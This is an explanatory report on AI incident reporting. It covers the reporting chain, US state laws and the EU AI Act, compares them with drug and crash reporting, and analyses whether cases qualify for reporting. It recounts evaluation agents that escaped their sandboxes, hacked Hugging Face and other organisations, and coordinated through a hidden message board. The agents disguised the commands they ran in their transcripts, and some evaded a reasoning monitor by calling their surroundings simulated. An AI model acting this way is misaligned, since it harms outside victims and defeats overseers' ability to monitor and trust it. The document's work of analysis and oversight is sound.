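# Why AI developers underreport incidents and what mandatory reporting achieves

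## What incident reporting is and who must do it

Incident reporting is the practice of notifying an authority when a product or system has caused harm or broken a safety limit. Airlines, drug makers and carmakers have had to report incidents for decades, while AI developers only recently became subject to similar rules. The European Union included a reporting requirement in its AI Act in 2024. In September 2025, California became the first US state to require reporting from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), and New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

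Governments want these reports for several reasons. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, makes the basic argument that no safety policy prevents every bad outcome, so governments need a way to learn about harms that appear once people are using a model. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, at a time when lawmakers risk entrenching bad rules if they act early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. The findings in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the final text of that state's law, place more emphasis on telling public authorities promptly about emerging dangers.

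These aims require different kinds of reports. A warning has to arrive within hours or days and can be rough. Evidence for policy can arrive months later but has to be more complete. If a tally misses an unknown share of incidents, it is hard to tell whether a rise means that AI is becoming more dangerous or that companies are disclosing more.

### Incidents, near misses and reports

An incident is an event in which an AI system, a drug or a vehicle causes harm or breaches a safety limit. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, it is an incident if the patient takes it and falls ill, but a near miss if a pharmacist catches the error first. A model that breaks out of its test environment has breached a safety limit, so this counts as an incident even if nobody is hurt.

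*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use and finds that they differ on whether an incident must have caused harm. The AI Incident Database, a public archive that accepts submissions from anyone, counts both harm and "near harm". The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) counts only events that led to harm, directly or indirectly, and the EU AI Act's definition is similar. The choice affects what people can learn from the records, because near misses are more common than accidents and often have the same causes. Industries with long safety histories collect near misses systematically, but the paper found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

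Incidents are also hard to count. One fault in a model with a hundred million users can produce the same harm thousands of times in a day, and Sidhu and colleagues list whether that counts as one incident or thousands as an open problem. Legislatures have mostly avoided the general term "incident". California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" and the EU defines a "serious incident", and the duty to report covers only events in those narrower categories.

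Reporting is mandatory when the law requires someone to report, whether or not anyone enforces the requirement, and voluntary when there is no such duty. One statute can contain both kinds. SB 53's reporting section, reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving their frontier models, encourages them to report incidents involving their non-frontier models, and lets members of the public report through the same channel. That channel is an online portal for confidential filings, according to *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, a web page of California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

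Reporting an incident to a regulator is different from disclosing it to the public, and either can happen without the other. In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox (an isolated environment for running software), reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI itself made this public, although California's law, SB 53, did not require it to report the break-in to the state, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) recounts. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the state put the event below the law's reporting threshold. When a developer does file a report under SB 53, it usually stays with the government and is exempt from public records requests.

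### The reporting chain

Five steps lie between an event and a usable report. Someone has to notice the event. Someone has to judge that it meets the reporting threshold, the legal test of which events count. The company then has to decide to file, it has to file on time, and its report has to describe the event accurately. These steps form the reporting chain. Let p1 be the share of reportable events that somebody notices, p2 the share of those noticed events that staff judge reportable, p3 the share of those that the company files, p4 the share of filings that arrive on time, and p5 the share of timely filings that are accurate. The share of events that end in a usable report is the product:

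usable share = p1 × p2 × p3 × p4 × p5

The formula doesn't require the steps to be independent, because each share is conditional on the step before it. It holds even when one cause, such as an overworked safety team, weakens several steps. It goes wrong when the shares come from different populations, for example if someone multiplies one careful company's rate of noticing incidents by a whole industry's rate of reporting them on time.

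Suppose reporting takes five steps and each succeeds 80% of the time. Of 1,000 reportable events, somebody notices 800, and staff judge 640 of those reportable. The company files reports on 512, gets about 410 in on time, and describes about 328 of those accurately. Only about 33% of the events lead to a usable report, even though no single step looks bad.

For the overall share to reach 80%, the rate at every step would have to be about 96%. Raising a single step from 80% to 90% increases the overall share only from 33% to 37%. The overall share also can't exceed the rate at the weakest step, so if developers notice only 20% of events, at most 20% can end in usable reports. A legal mandate most directly affects whether developers file and whether they meet the deadline. If a law raised both of those rates to 100% in the example, the usable share would rise to 51%. The remaining losses would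 be events that nobody noticed, that staff misjudged or that the company described badly.

The answer also depends on which incidents are counted. The underreporting rate is the share of legally reportable events that companies did not report. It excludes the Hugging Face break-in, because the law didn't require a report. If all incidents are counted, the break-in is included but drops out at the second step. A regulator could therefore see a very low underreporting rate and still know little, simply because the legal threshold is high. Whether a report is "usable" also depends on its purpose. A report that arrives a month late is useless as a warning but can still be counted in statistics, so anyone who only wants a count can leave out p4, which raises the example to 41%.

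### Two older systems

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs safety reporting for medicines already on sale. Doctors, pharmacists and patients may report suspected harm from a drug to the FDA or the manufacturer, but they generally have no legal duty to do so. Manufacturers must pass on the reports they receive, within 15 calendar days if the reaction is serious and not listed on the drug's label, and in periodic batches otherwise. The FDA collects all these reports in one database, for many years the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), and its staff look for drugs that appear alongside a particular reaction more often than chance would explain. Specialists call this spontaneous reporting because it relies on people sending in reports rather than on a systematic search for cases. Medical devices come under a similar scheme, except that hospitals, as well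 as manufacturers, have a legal duty to report deaths and serious injuries.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, issued its Standing General Order in 2021. The order applies to named companies that make or operate vehicles with automated driving or certain kinds of driver assistance. They must report qualifying crashes in which the system was running at the time or at any point in the 30 seconds before. The original order gave them one day to report the more serious crashes, and a June 2025 amendment extended this to five. They report less serious crashes of automated vehicles monthly. NHTSA publishes the reports as data files, leaving out what the companies claim is confidential business information.

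The comparison is useful because different people hold the facts in each case. Most witnesses to drug reactions are among millions of patients and clinicians. Each sees only a few cases and few are required to report them, so the manufacturer may never hear of an event. Crash data are held by a small number of companies whose vehicles record what happened. Whether a crash goes unreported depends mainly on what those companies can detect, how they interpret the order and whether they obey it.

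Both situations occur in AI. When a chatbot user comes to harm, the witnesses are the user, their family or a doctor, much as with a drug, and the developer may have a transcript without knowing what happened afterward. When a model misbehaves inside a laboratory, the developer has the logs and may be the only one who knows. The Hugging Face case was unusual because the laboratory event had an outside victim.

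### The legal duties in December 2026

All three state laws require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. They define a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The reporting form is short and covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. The text of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act comes from an amendment that the governor signed on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois governor signed the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

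| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Maximum fine | What becomes public | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Any frontier developer | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1m per violation, large developers only | No individual reports; anonymised yearly summary to the legislature and governor from 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2026 |
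| New York RAISE Act | Any frontier developer | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk, as in California | $1m, then $3m for each later violation, large developers only | No individual reports; anonymised yearly summary from 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Any frontier developer | State emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk, as in California | $1m, then $3m for each later violation, large developers only | No individual reports; anonymised yearly summary by 1 January 2029 | 1 January 2027 |
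| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident occurred | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Member states set penalties; the Act's ceiling for breaches of provider duties is €15m or 3% of world turnover | No duty to publish reports | 2 August 2026 on paper; in practice probably 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
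| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Signatories whose models carry "systemic risk" | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | €15m or 3% of world turnover, under the Act itself | No duty to publish reports | Underlying duty since 2 August 2025; fines since 2 August 2026 |

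The deadlines differ in when they start as well as in length. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, but the statute leaves open how sure a company must be that an incident occurred before the period begins. Illinois's 72 hours start when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, which makes it harder to delay the deadline with a long internal inquiry. New York uses the same test but adds a formal determination as an alternative starting point. Because the two are joined by "or", a company could argue that the later one applies.

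All frontier developers must report incidents, but only large ones, those with annual revenue above $500 million, can be fined for failing to do so. A start-up can spend heavily on training long before it earns that much, and until then it must report but faces no fine if it doesn't. For a company just above the threshold, the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or about 0.2% of annual revenue.

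All three states also let a developer meet the duty by complying with an equivalent federal rule, once the state has designated one. New York would still ask for copies of the reports. Congress has been slow to produce such a rule, and in August 2026 The Next Web described Congress as deadlocked.

The reporting duty in Article 73 of the EU AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the amendment postpones the main obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for systems inside products that already have their own safety rules. Article 73 is in a different chapter of the Act, so the delay does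 not formally apply to it. But the provisions that determine which systems are high-risk are among those postponed, and without them it is hard to see whom Article 73 binds. The duty therefore most likely has no practical effect before December 2027.

General-purpose models fall under another part of the Act. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk, the EU's term for the most capable ones, to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code of practice sets deadlines in days. Signing the code is voluntary, but Article 55 applies whether or not a company signs. As of December 2026, the only reporting duties that bind frontier developers are California's and those in Article 55.

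California's reporting threshold may change soon. In August 2026 OpenAI asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, which would cover events like its own break-in. The Governor of California's press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (18 November 2026) announced a state report whose recommendations include wider incident reporting. These are still proposals, and the first official figures will be based on the existing threshold. The first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the entry *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* in the State of California's official register of agency reports. It will cover only incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed, in anonymised and aggregated form, and the office must leave out anything that would compromise trade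 secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. A low count would be weak evidence that little went wrong in 2026, because the year's best-known escape did not qualify.

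## Incidents that developers fail to notice

A developer can only report an incident that it has detected. A reporting law does little to improve detection because its deadlines start only once the developer has evidence of an incident, so a developer that never looks through its logs may never have to file a report.

From the outside, a company that has missed an incident looks the same as one that is hiding it, since neither files anything. Telling them apart requires internal records showing which alerts went off, who read them, and what those people concluded at the time. The distinction matters for enforcement because a fine can change the behaviour of a company that knows and stays silent, but does much less for one that lacks the monitoring to know. In a large organisation, one team may also see something odd while the people who would have understood it never hear about it. This happened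 at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's incidents, as far as anyone has established, had gone entirely unnoticed.

### How OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face became public in the second half of July 2026, but the events behind it began in the spring. The fullest account is OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, with its usual safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. The test used agents, copies of a model that each work through a long task with software tools. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, though GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, played a smaller part.

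The first warning came during training in May. By 26 May, agents had found a way onto the internet and were leaving messages for one another on an internal server meant to supply software packages. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the server this way and also saw instances of forbidden internet access.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package server to communicate. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Heavy agent traffic brought the server down late on 4 July. After another alert on 5 July, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it with tighter access, told the vendor about the flaw on 6 July and restarted its cyber tests on 7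 July.

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for this response did not know about the message board or see why it mattered, although other responders had found it eight days earlier. They seem to have treated the episode as a software flaw, which they fixed. The models' attacks on their own test environment remained unexplained.

Agents were back on the internet by 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined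 the attack. None of this set off an alarm at OpenAI at the time. The company had automated monitors that read the reasoning that models write out as they work, but it was not running them on these evaluations (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself. Its anomaly-detection system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, linked several signals and flagged the compromise. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of Hugging Face's 27 July report, the intruder carried out 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Much of this happened over a weekend, and Hugging Face later listed paging a responder within minutes "any day of the week" among its fixes, which suggests that the weekend slowed its response. The company announced the intrusion on 16 July in *Security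 incident disclosure* (2026). It attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system but said it did not know which model was behind it.

The next day, 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, OpenAI's security tool raised an alert about a separate attack by agents, this one on OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Responders investigating that alert on 20 July found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside account, and they warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation, which had also turned up the name of OpenAI's package server. OpenAI published its admission on 21 July.

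OpenAI therefore discovered its part in the break-in through a different attack. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, the 19 July alert would not have gone off, and OpenAI would probably have found out only if Hugging Face had traced the server name and contacted the company.

The public learned the rest in stages. OpenAI's first statement (2026) named the models and the evaluation but did not mention the warnings in May, June and early July. A week later the company added that agents had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services. It first described the message board on 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). The 37-page technical report and the 91-page study by Wijk and colleagues both came out on 26 August. Axios put the earlier warnings in its headline, *OpenAI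 saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

About eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the day OpenAI linked its models to the Hugging Face intrusion, and it told the public a day later. Those dates suggest that almost all of the delay came from not noticing. But the escape onto the internet in May was itself an incident, whatever the law required, and a team at OpenAI saw it. Reporting of the May escape therefore failed at the second step of the chain, judgement, while reporting of the July intrusion failed at the first, noticing.

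The account of who knew what inside OpenAI also depends on OpenAI's own statements. Wijk and colleagues did not examine the company's investigation process, which was outside the agreed scope of their study, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their text. The enquiry of 17 July makes deliberate concealment less likely, although a company that already suspected itself could have sent the same message. Hugging Face's records can confirm when the two companies spoke, but not what anyone at OpenAI believed on 16 July.

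### Anthropic's search of its own logs

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic began searching its own evaluation records for similar cases. It selected 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet and looked for signs that they had. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports three incidents, the earliest from April, in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The incidents occurred across six runs, or about one run in 23,500.

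All of them happened in exercises built by an outside partner, Irregular. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither company knew. In one incident, four runs attacked a real company that shared its name with the exercise's fictional target and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 outside systems downloaded and ran it. The registry's automatic security checks removed the package within an hour, but the removal did not lead anyone to trace the package to Anthropic.

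Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the first day of the search, identified the three incidents on the second and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. By the time it published, it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything. This suggests that victims cannot be relied on to make up for a developer's poor monitoring. Hugging Face's security team caught the intruder within days, but these organisations might never have found out.

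The first search also missed an incident. Anthropic had used an AI agent to choose which runs' transcripts to examine, and the agent left out a group of runs that had also had internet access. Staff found the group in August while gathering files for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently. It contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January 2026, about seven months earlier. Reading the original 141,006 runs more carefully would not have helped, because the error was in choosing which runs to search.

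Anthropic then expanded its search to about 481 million transcripts, according to its follow-up assessment of the four incidents. The new set included all transcripts from the company's Frontier Red Team (the group that tests its models for dangerous abilities), along with many evaluations unrelated to hacking, training environments and the logs of subordinate agents. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2% of the total, which Claude then reviewed. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

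No other frontier developer appears to have published both the number of runs it searched and the number of incidents it found. OpenAI came closest. In its July update, it reported that models had accessed a few outside accounts in other evaluations and that it had found no other activity as severe as the Hugging Face break-in, but it did not give the number of runs it had searched. For its technical report, it reviewed millions of training and evaluation runs and published trends in misbehaviour, but no count of incidents. In a separate post on tests by outside evaluators, OpenAI disclosed that a misconfigured environment had let models reach the public internet, and promised to review its own approach. It is impossible to tell whether the remaining developers searched and found nothing or did not search.

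### What a log search can establish

A search of this kind can prove that incidents happened and give a minimum count, but it is much weaker evidence that there were no others.

Anthropic's second scan began by looking for signs of internet access, so it was not designed to find models that did damage without leaving the company's network or gave users dangerous advice. Its conclusion also covers only cases of "similar or worse severity", and Anthropic had found less severe ones. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that models in the company's internal evaluations had used several sandbox misconfigurations, without compromising any outside systems.

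Finding the four known incidents again is limited evidence that the scan would catch others. A scan that catches only half of all such incidents would still catch all of any given four about one time in 16. The four were also not a random test, since Anthropic knew what they looked like when it designed the scan.

The reviewing model can also be wrong. Anthropic tested an existing monitor that reads transcripts after the fact on the first three incidents. In the malicious package incident, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor had accepted this. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, the share rose to about 50%. The monitor would have flagged the other two incidents, but in one of them probably only because the model had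 noticed the harm and written about it. The large scan used a different procedure and did find the package incident. Still, an automated reader is most likely to miss an incident when the model never mentions anything wrong in the transcript.

The transcripts themselves may not be fully reliable. Wijk and colleagues found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated from the Hugging Face episode, agents had in places made it look as if they had run a different command from the one they ran, always on a small scale. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it had observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records.

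Records that a model can't edit, such as network traffic, are a useful check. On 28 July, the security team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine cyber evaluation, and contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it. AISI then found that agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, across 10 of the 122 runs of one challenge. It had deliberately given the models internet access, which helps explain why the rate was so much higher than Anthropic's. AISI's staff may have been unusually alert a week after OpenAI's admission, but the case still suggests that the months of delay at Anthropic were not inevitable.

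Anthropic says it missed the incidents because its monitoring had concentrated on other uses of its models. It watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for most it ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. The largest gap in monitoring was in outside partners' evaluations. Sampling often misses rare events. If reviewers had examined a random 5% of the 141,006 runs, they would have had about a 26% chance of including at least one of the six bad ones.

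OpenAI says the monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is probably right, but OpenAI had improved its monitors on the behaviour that the incident revealed. The result is therefore better evidence that the monitors would catch a repeat of the July incident than that they would catch an unfamiliar failure.

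Another lapse at Anthropic shows how long a problem can last when it has no visible effect. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. Anthropic overlooked the gap in its first Risk Report, published in February 2026, because it had not considered its platforms for human feedback a source of risk. A later check marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the model's defences, and staff who read those 62 found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that it was now more likely to have similar problems it did not know about.

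Outsiders have little means of checking any of this. In August, Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, asked Anthropic whether anyone there or at Irregular had seen unusual activity before 23 July. In a letter of 2 September, Casar (2026) complained that the company had not answered this question, and asked again whether it had collected network logs and who was responsible for reading them. He also pointed out that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested its own systems would have caught the incidents. Answers to these questions would help show whether a company failed to notice an incident or noticed it and did not report it, but even a member of Congress could not get them by letter.

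### Tesla's crash data

Carmakers have a similar problem, even though a crash is much easier to recognise than a misbehaving model. In April 2024 NHTSA closed an investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system. The agency found that Tesla does not learn of some crashes involving Autopilot, including severe ones, and that the data Tesla's cars send back cover only a minority of the crashes that police record.

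A Tesla usually sends crash data over the mobile network only after a crash violent enough to fire the airbags or the devices that tighten the seat belts. Most crashes in police records are milder than that. To send the data, the car also needs a signal and an antenna that has survived the impact. The Standing General Order requires a company to report only the crashes it has notice of, so Tesla does not have to report a crash that it never learns about from its data, a customer or the news.

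Airbag triggers miss some kinds of crashes more than others. Missing minor collisions is tolerable if the aim is to find serious harm. But a car that hits a pedestrian or cyclist may not slow sharply enough to fire its airbags, so the trigger can also miss crashes that kill someone outside the car. Anthropic's scan for signs of internet access has the same limitation, because it finds only events with those signs, which are a proxy for only one kind of harm.

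NHTSA could detect the gap in a manufacturer's crash data because police file crash reports whether or not the car transmits one, and the regulator can compare the police reports with those the manufacturer receives. There is no comparable independent record of AI incidents. The closest equivalent is detection by a victim with a good security team, but only one of the organisations in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases is known to have noticed an intrusion itself.

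### Harm that happens out of the developer's sight

In the cases discussed so far, the developer or a partner working for it held logs that the developer could have read. The developer has no such logs for much of the use of AI.

Open-weight models are the clearest example. Their developers publish the parameters, so anyone can run the models on their own machines without the developer receiving any record of it. When Hugging Face investigated its attack, the safeguards on commercial models blocked analysis of the attack data because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company instead ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own servers, and noted with approval that no data had left its systems. Attackers who use open-weight models get the same privacy. On 16 July Hugging Face could not tell whether the intruder was using an open-weight model or a commercial one with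 its safeguards bypassed. If it was an open-weight model, its developer would have had no logs to settle the question and would most likely have learned of the attack from the news.

When a business builds a model into its own product, the developer may see the model's input and output text, though under some contracts it doesn't keep even that. The developer doesn't see what the customer's software does next. If an agent deletes the wrong records or a hospital acts on a faulty summary, the evidence is in the customer's systems, and the customer may blame its own software or staff. Even a complete transcript may not reveal the harm. When testing its monitors, Anthropic noted that in one of its incidents it was hard to tell from the transcript alone that any harm had occurred.

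Harm that builds up slowly is even harder to notice, because there may be no single event to report. A person might grow dependent on a chatbot over months, or follow a long run of slightly bad medical advice, without any one conversation looking alarming. Drug regulators face the same problem. A doctor readily reports a strange rash that appears the day after a first dose, but is much less likely to connect a painkiller with an elderly patient's heart attack, because elderly patients have heart attacks anyway. Researchers find such effects by comparing rates of illness between people who take the drug and similar people who don't. A chatbot developer could store every user conversation and still lack the medical records and comparison group that such a study needs.

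## Which events the rules count

After someone notices an event, company staff must decide whether the law covers it. Some events go unreported because staff judge carelessly or in their own interest, but the law's wording can exclude far more.

Most thresholds have four parts. The trigger is the kind of fact that starts the duty to report, which can be a harm, a risk of harm or a type of behaviour. The causal link is the connection required between the product and that fact. The severity level is how serious an event must be to count, and exclusions remove whole classes of event, however severe. A change to any one part can cancel the effect of the others. For example, a long list of harms achieves little if the company need only report those it has proved its product caused.

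### Drug and crash thresholds

The FDA's 15-day rule for drug manufacturers covers reactions that are both serious and unexpected. A reaction is serious if it kills the patient, threatens their life, puts them in hospital or keeps them there longer, or causes lasting disability or a birth defect. Other events can also count as serious if, in medical judgement, they needed treatment to prevent one of those outcomes. A reaction is unexpected if the drug's label does not list it, or lists only a milder or vaguer version. For example, liver failure is unexpected if the label mentions only raised liver enzymes.

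The rules deliberately set a low bar for causation. When a doctor or patient contacts the company about a suspected reaction, nobody has to show that the drug caused it, and filing a report is not an admission that it did. The number of urgent reports stays manageable because only unexpected reactions require them, while well-known side effects are reported to the FDA in periodic batches.

The rules for medical devices also cover some near misses. A manufacturer must report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a repeat would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury. For example, it would probably have to report an infusion pump that delivered ten times the set dose while not connected to a patient.

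NHTSA's Standing General Order relies on facts that a company can check with little medical or legal judgement. Under the original order, the more serious crashes were those that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag, left a vehicle needing a tow, or involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Fault is irrelevant, so a robotaxi hit from behind at a red light can count.

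The order covers crashes in which driver assistance was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, because the system can switch off at the last moment. In 2022 NHTSA examined 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot had hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles, and found that on average Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before impact. If the order had covered only systems active at impact, companies could have left such crashes out of their reports.

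The June 2025 amendment lengthened the order's main deadline and narrowed which crashes count. A driver-assistance crash no longer counts just because a vehicle needed towing. For automated vehicles, the minor crashes that companies report monthly now count only if the expected property damage exceeds $1,000. A robotaxi scrape that cost $600 to repair was reportable in May 2025 but not in July. Published totals could fall after June 2025 entirely because of the new thresholds, so anyone tracking safety over time first has to apply the narrower test to the older crashes.

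### California's four categories

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives them no names, but they can be labelled as follows:

1. Weight theft: someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), alters them or copies them out, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
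2. Catastrophe: a "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
3. Loss of control: a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. Deception: a frontier model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

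Two of the four depend on catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or assault without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes information already available in similar form from a source other than an AI model, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm involving a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

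The rules set uneven thresholds for harm. Weight theft or loss of control must be reported if one person is injured, while the catastrophe category requires a disaster large enough to be a top news story. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft until someone was hurt.

To address opponents' concerns, lawmakers narrowed some categories in an earlier version of the bill to events that actually result in harm, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for a hearing on 11 September 2025. The law's whistleblower chapter still has some broader wording. It counts theft of model weights that damages property, even if nobody is injured (Public.Law, *Labor Code section 1107*). That definition helps determine which employees the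 whistleblower rules protect, but it does not widen the company's own duty to report.

The cuts also weakened the 24-hour rule for emergencies. The rule applies only to an event that already counts as a critical safety incident and could soon kill or badly hurt someone. Three of the four categories require harm to have occurred already, so the rule mostly covers further harm. The committee's analysis gives the example of a developer that detects its model has helped someone build a biological weapon. Under the statute's wording, that discovery would be a critical safety incident only if the model had also deceived its developer or the weapon had already caused harm. A responsible company would surely call the police, but SB 53 does not clearly require it to.

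### The EU's serious incident

The EU AI Act's definition starts from outcomes and is much wider. An incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

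Harm to one person is enough for an event to count, even if the model did nothing on a list of dangerous behaviours. The word "indirectly" extends the rules to harm that occurs through a human decision, as when a doctor chooses the wrong treatment because software misread a scan. The fundamental-rights category also covers events without physical injury, such as a recruitment system unlawfully rejecting older applicants.

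Article 73 requires a provider of a high-risk system to report once it has established a causal link between the system and a serious incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The code of practice for general-purpose models sets a similar threshold of reasonable suspicion. It also makes serious cybersecurity breaches reportable in their own right, including cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights out of the developer's systems. In California, neither would be reportable unless it involved injury, deception or catastrophe.

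However, the Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before it reaches the market. If a company uses its most capable models internally for months before release, this exclusion could cover the period when the strangest behaviour first appears.

### Did the Hugging Face break-in qualify?

Three of California's four categories do not apply, because the break-in injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion. The remaining category is deception. Arnold and Llerena (2026) analyzed it in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* in July, when little was public about how the agents had behaved.

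The first question was whether the models had used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. They had bypassed the company's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which looks like deception. But they might have been using every available means to solve the task, and nobody outside the company knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The statute does not define deception, which is hard to establish if it depends on what a model intended.

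Evidence published since then strengthens the case for deception. Wijk and colleagues' August study found that agents had sometimes disguised the commands they ran, and Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, describes the agents as leaving one another secret messages. But OpenAI says no tampering reached the logs its monitors see, which weakens the case because the deception must serve to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Stealing Hugging Face's credentials does not help satisfy this element, because the model must deceive its own developer.

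The evaluation exclusion covers only "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and the behaviour is deceiving the developer, so an evaluation that provokes deception by accident is not excluded. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking against set targets. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the wording supports their reading.

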